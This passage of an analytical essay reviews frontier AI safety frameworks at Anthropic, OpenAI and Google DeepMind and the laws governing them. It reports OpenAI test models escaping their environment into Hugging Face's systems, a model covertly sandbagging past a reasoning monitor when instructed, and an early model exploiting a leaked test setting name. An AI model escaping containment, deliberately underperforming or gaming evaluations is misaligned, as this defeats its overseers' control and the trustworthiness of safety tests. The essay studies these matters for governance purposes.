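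The shift makes outside review more important, because a reader can't easily test whether a company's monitoring works or its model is trustworthy. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR and had to rely only on the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions. The company gave METR much greater access for its study of the separate AI research threshold.

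### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI that helps build better AI could shorten the time available for developing safeguards. Anthropic therefore set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the two conditions in the July version of the policy:

1. Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
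2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic had changed its AI research threshold since its previous risk report, so this was a recent definition.

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 investigating the acceleration of AI R&D at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff studied data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

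Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI assistance. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That would still meet Anthropic's threshold as Cotra describes it, because the factor of two applies to overall progress.

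METR's comparison period may also make the acceleration look smaller than it would against the policy's baseline, which is the fastest pace of progress before AI contributed much. AI was already helping with some research by 2025. If it had sped up progress before October of that year, the policy's baseline would be slower than METR's. However, most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may have been slower.

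Outsiders can't check much of this. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. That worry is legitimate, because a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up research might help rivals do the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress demand the full report.

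### The August report and a factor of 1.97

METR also criticized what Anthropic had told the public in August. The company had acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private report that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators.

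A difference of 0.03 is negligible when reasonable methods give answers from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's sentence was compatible with its best estimate, but it made a very uncertain number sound clearly on one side of a cutoff. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models covered by the report posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

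This is evidence against the hope that a company will be candid once it no longer has to pause. Crossing a threshold still affects a company's reputation, and perhaps its share price, so the company is still tempted to stay just below it. But the episode also reflects well on Anthropic's decision to let METR see the private report, because otherwise nobody outside the company would have known about the difference.

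In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded on November 6 that Anthropic already had. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

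Counting expected progress toward the threshold is sensible, because a company that waits to observe the acceleration has less time to prepare for it. It also meant Anthropic could declare the threshold met without conceding that its August statement had been wrong.

### What crossing the threshold required

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop training. Under the current policy, the main consequence is that Anthropic has to explain in its risk reports the danger from automated research and why its safeguards are sufficient.

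Earlier versions of the policy would probably have required more. In 2023, Anthropic's first guess at ASL-4 included models whose weights would give a malicious AI developer a massive boost. It thought protecting them would require making theft prohibitively costly even for governments. The 2025 versions required at least ASL-4 security for AI that dramatically accelerated progress. They defined that acceleration differently, so the November finding might not have met their threshold. If it had, Anthropic would have had to stop unless it had security that it now doubts any company can achieve alone.

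### The statement of November 18

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cited its February decision to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed, as did some people who want faster AI development. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

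People who want AI to go faster and people who want it to stop disagree about what Anthropic should do instead, but they can agree that its conduct doesn't match its warnings. The signers had a fair point about that. Warning about a danger while helping to create it isn't necessarily hypocritical if taking part reduces the danger. But that defense depends on Anthropic behaving more cautiously than whoever would take its place, and the commitment to pause had been its clearest evidence of that.

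### Six weeks without pretraining

Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model. Amodei explained that training would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted a higher standard of alignment and better security for the model's weights. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay.

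Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into better capabilities.

Anthropic stopped a training run because its security and alignment weren't good enough for the next model, which is very close to the pause it had promised in 2023. Amodei still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely.

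The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 percent of six weeks. Two likely reasons for the small effect are that Anthropic's smaller experiments continued and that its competitors kept working.

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the forecasters' estimate, because Anthropic can lose much of its lead in six weeks while the date when somebody builds a dangerous model barely changes. That supports Anthropic's argument in February that one company's pause does little to slow the industry.

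But Anthropic's main reason for promising a pause in 2023 was to avoid possessing a model that it couldn't protect or control. Even if a pause postponed dangerous capabilities by only two days, it would be worthwhile if better security stopped someone from stealing the next model.

### Which commitments survived

Anthropic kept its most important commitment from 2023 the first time it mattered, when it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards. It also kept many of its procedural promises. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, notes that requirements such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer and updating the policy regularly continued through the policy's version 2 series. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late. Its disclosure of such a minor failure suggests that it took its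 rules seriously.

Anthropic changed several commitments before they could constrain it. In October 2024, it turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint that called for further assessment. It also dropped its promise to define ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model. Anthropic did much of this work anyway, adding a fourth-level weapons threshold in March 2025 and checking Opus 4 against it. The change in May 2025 is more troubling because Anthropic narrowed a security standard days before it had to comply. Anthropic removed the commitment to pause after almost two and a half years, without ever having announced a pause under it.

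Anthropic had good reason to make some of these revisions, because it had learned more since writing the original rules. It wrote in 2023 that it was "building the airplane while flying it", and its policy would have been worse if it had never corrected its early guesses. But Anthropic was rewriting rules that it was itself bound by, and it usually knew better than outsiders how close its next model was to the threshold.

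Anthropic's November delay, pause in releases, 14-day wait and decision to give METR access were all voluntary. They may do more good than the old rule would have, since Anthropic delayed training without waiting for a test to require it. However, employees, customers and rivals can't plan around a decision that Anthropic makes privately and announces afterward. Under the 2023 policy, they could have asked whether the measures required for the next level were ready before training resumed. In January, Anthropic will decide for itself whether its security and alignment have improved enough.

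## Capability thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, publish thresholds at which they say they will add safeguards. OpenAI held back a model for fear of misuse years before any of these policies existed.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt for several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI released only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

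OpenAI justified the final release of GPT-2 mainly by saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It also cited a survey by Cornell researchers, which found that people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next-largest version's, and a detector that recognized about 95 percent of the full model's output. OpenAI wasn't arguing that the model was incapable of harm, since other researchers had shown that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda.

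The absence of misuse was weak evidence about the full model, since few people had been able to use it. A better reason for the release was that two other researchers had published their own copy of the model in August. After that, withholding the original did little to prevent misuse.

### The Preparedness Framework of 2023 and 2025

OpenAI published its first general policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and rewrote it in April 2025.

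| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks tracked | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | Risk of medium or below after safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
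| Condition for further development | Risk of high or below after safeguards | At Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| If a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards |

The conditions set out by OpenAI (2023) applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so a very capable model could still qualify for release. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI first assesses what a model can do, and then whether the safeguards are good enough for a model with those capabilities.

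A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology and chemistry, this means giving a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. OpenAI must secure a High model during development and have safeguards against misuse ready before release. A model reaches the Critical level if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat, for example by helping an expert develop a novel pathogen. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

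*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, found the framework's structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because a company that promises to "sufficiently minimize" a risk without giving a number or a test has promised to do whatever it later considers enough.

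OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework. Under the 2023 version, a model would have been rated critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own natural interest. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a response from society doesn't relieve OpenAI of responsibility. OpenAI could at least have kept persuasion as a subject of research with little effort, since the framework already has a research category for risks that don't yet meet its criteria. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to that category.

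### The clause about competitors

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

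The safeguards OpenAI requires would otherwise depend mainly on what its own model can do, but this clause makes them also depend on what a competitor has done. They could therefore become weaker while the model remained just as dangerous.

The reasoning resembles the case for releasing GPT-2. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's filters may prevent few attacks while inconveniencing legitimate users. This is a reasonable argument about misuse, but the clause also covers models that act without permission. The argument is poor there, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own model any less likely to break into someone's computers.

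*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, who campaigns for limits on AI. OpenAI wrote that it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's to avoid a "race to the bottom". This prevents OpenAI from having weaker safeguards than a careless company, but it still lets OpenAI lower them nearly to that company's level. If every developer had the same clause, none could use it to be the first to weaken its safeguards.

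Competitors can also affect the outcome in a less visible way. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". The three conditions don't apply to that judgment, so OpenAI could give a rival's conduct some weight without announcing that it had lowered a standard.

### The first models treated as High

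In April 2025, OpenAI still relied on an inability argument. It wrote that "our models' own limitations" had given it confidence that the models were safe to release, and that even without safeguards they weren't capable enough to pose severe risks. It expected this to change soon.

In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier picked out conversations about biology and a reasoning model checked them for dangerous content. It also suspended abusive accounts and paid outsiders to find weaknesses.

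The evidence in biology was still indirect more than a year later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of whether Astra, released in September 2026, had reached the High level. OpenAI had based each test's pass mark on the performance of human experts.

| Test | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
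| Correcting errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column matters because OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse many of these questions. If OpenAI had counted refusals as wrong answers, Astra would have seemed to fall well short on practical knowledge, when it may only have declined to answer. Counting every refusal as correct gives an upper bound on Astra's score, which is the right choice when the danger is underrating a model.

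Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI concluded it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High. The tests measure whether the model knows as much as people with doctorates, but the threshold concerns whether a novice could make a weapon with the model's help. OpenAI thinks trials with novices in real laboratories might change its conclusion.

The first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released in February 2026. This was also a precaution, since OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate cyberattacks from start to finish. The company added automated monitoring and reserved some advanced abilities for users who had verified that they were doing defensive work. By September, OpenAI had retired the tests it had used to assess the High level in cybersecurity, including a set of hacking puzzles,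 because newer models did so well on them.

When OpenAI was unsure, it chose more protection in both areas, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. This is good evidence that companies don't always use an inconclusive test to justify less protection. But OpenAI's decisions concerned the High level. That level mostly requires filters and monitoring, which a company can add while still selling the model, whereas the Critical level can require the company to stop developing a model.

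### Astra reaches the Critical level

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Developers need this kind of test to argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, but a capable enough model can cause the harm during the test.

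Astra was not involved, but OpenAI soon had reason to worry about it as well:

- **August 7.** OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.
- **August 18.** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in some training after the Hugging Face incident. The company's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.
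- **August 28.** OpenAI restarted the large run under new requirements.
- **September 1.** OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release.
- **September 3.** OpenAI released Astra, 27 days after it had first said that the model might be Critical.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

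The evidence was much more direct than in biology. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that Astra had partly remembered the answers. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August. In that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

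OpenAI could plausibly have argued against the designation on the grounds that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. It deserves credit for not doing so.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The 2025 framework required it to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI halted some work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. It can argue that in August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and that the safeguards were ready when it confirmed the level in September. But the framework had no standard for Critical safeguards that an outsider could check them against. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update.

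To safeguard Astra, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated its training from the internet and used software tools to monitor everything it did. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test where attackers tried to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5 percent chance of success, would succeed at least once about 59 percent of the time. This makes the separate classifiers that check each conversation very important.

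### Models that could fail a test on purpose

OpenAI still relies on inability arguments for the thresholds that Astra has not crossed. It concluded that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement. A model reaches High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would, compared with what they could do in 2024.

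For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI kept one of its three old tests and replaced the other two with three new ones. Astra fell short on all four, although it came fairly close on one, predicting which variants of a harmless virus would assemble properly (0.528 against a pass mark of 0.600). OpenAI acknowledged that the pass marks for the three new tests were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

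A low score supports an inability argument only if the model was trying. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11 percent of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

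A low score from a model like Astra is therefore weaker evidence than the same score from an older model. This doesn't mean that Astra deliberately underperformed in the biology tests, since OpenAI had to instruct it to underperform. Under the 2025 framework, testers were already supposed to overcome such underperformance or use a cautious upper bound. That bound is hard to set if nobody can tell which errors were deliberate.

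### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. For example, a model reaches the first level for weapons of mass destruction if its help significantly increases the harm expected from people with low or moderate resources.

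The company also runs early-warning tests with a lower "alert threshold", which a model should cross before it reaches the critical level. Under the first version, the company aimed to repeat the tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. When a model crosses the alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan. If a model reaches the critical level, the company must prepare a safety case, and a corporate committee must approve it before general release.

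In February 2025, Google DeepMind added recommended levels of security against theft and an approach to models that might deceive their overseers to its Frontier Safety Framework. It also said its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. This condition is broader than OpenAI's clause because it doesn't require the company to keep stronger safeguards than its least careful rival. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a capability level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework.

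Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in spring 2025. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level but that a later version might within months. The company said it had sped up its work on safeguards. In August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed the alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction. The company needed more evidence to decide whether the model had also reached the critical level, and released it with additional safeguards in the meantime.

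An alert threshold gives a company time to prepare. OpenAI has no intermediate stage, so it has to either treat a model it is unsure about as High or release it as if it were harmless. But outsiders can't tell what an alert obliges Google to do, because Google doesn't have to publish its response plan.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling it experimental, but did not publish the first safety report on it until about three weeks later. That August, sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking an international commitment to transparency. At the time, no law required Google to publish anything before release.

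### What the laws require

California and the European Union now regulate these frameworks, and New York is about to. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Its original version would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislature agreed to drop that ban. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

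| | Who sets the capability thresholds | What a company must do when it changes its framework | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The company | Publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | The company | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
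| EU code, published in July 2025 | The company, for risks the code names | Give the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

None of the three sets a capability threshold, but California's law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This is much lower than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's framework. The EU code requires companies to define measurable risk levels, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, and not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable by their own written criteria.

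The EU code has also led OpenAI to restore a risk category it had removed, harmful manipulation. The code names it as one of four risks that companies must assess, so it appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal obligations. But the requirement doesn't supply a good way to measure manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and defines no levels for it, whereas it defines three for each of the other risks.

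OpenAI has designated this newer document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53, though OpenAI (2026) still calls the older one the foundation of its approach. The newer document uses the same definition of the most dangerous hacking ability but omits the instruction to halt development and the clause about competitors. The instruction to halt, which would be the most burdensome commitment for OpenAI, is therefore in the document that the law is less likely to cover.

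A dispute in February had shown why it matters which promises are binding. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that the Preparedness Framework lists for models with High hacking ability. OpenAI, which wrote the framework, replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. The framework mentions long-range autonomy in its description of the risk but not in its list of safeguards.

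A company can lawfully loosen a threshold in all three places. As SB 53 is worded, it could raise a threshold and release a model the next day, as long as it explained and justified the change within a month. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These rules make it harder to change a threshold quietly, but they don't require the company to get anyone's permission.

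### Whether companies should be able to revise their frameworks

Early thresholds were guesses, and several of the tests were poor. In one of OpenAI's old biology tests, a model had to judge which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early versions of Astra inferred that only one would, because the name of a setting on the test computer included "single_true". If a law had required this test in 2023, companies would have had to keep using it. The 2023 framework also barely addressed models that misbehave inside the company, which was the problem in July 2026.

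With Astra, OpenAI applied its existing definition of Critical in August and delayed some of its training, though it could have rewritten the definition. This record is better than the usual objection would suggest, which is that a company can change a rule that binds it when the rule becomes burdensome. OpenAI's failure was that it had not specified which safeguards would be sufficient, the hardest part of the framework, so it had to decide this while preparing to release the model.

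The people who made that decision also worked for the company that would profit from the release. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Outsiders also tested Astra, but the framework gives the final decision to OpenAI's leadership, with oversight from a committee of its board.

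A waiting period would keep most of the benefits of revision. A company could tighten a threshold immediately, but a looser one would apply only to models whose training began after the company published the change. The company could still correct a bad test, but it would have much less reason to loosen a threshold a week before a release.

OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). None of the posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from October 7 to November 9 is a new version. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before OpenAI could continue any frontier training run of the kind it had paused. This would help with the weakness that Astra exposed, because OpenAI would have to make its safety case before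 training instead of only before release.

On November 30, OpenAI went further and called for thresholds shared by all the leading developers. According to a summary of the proposal, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before continuing, starting with evidence that people can monitor the model. OpenAI argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors. Shared thresholds address that problem better than a clause that lets each company weaken its safeguards when a rival does, but OpenAI has not yet specified the first threshold or what a developer would have to show to pass it.
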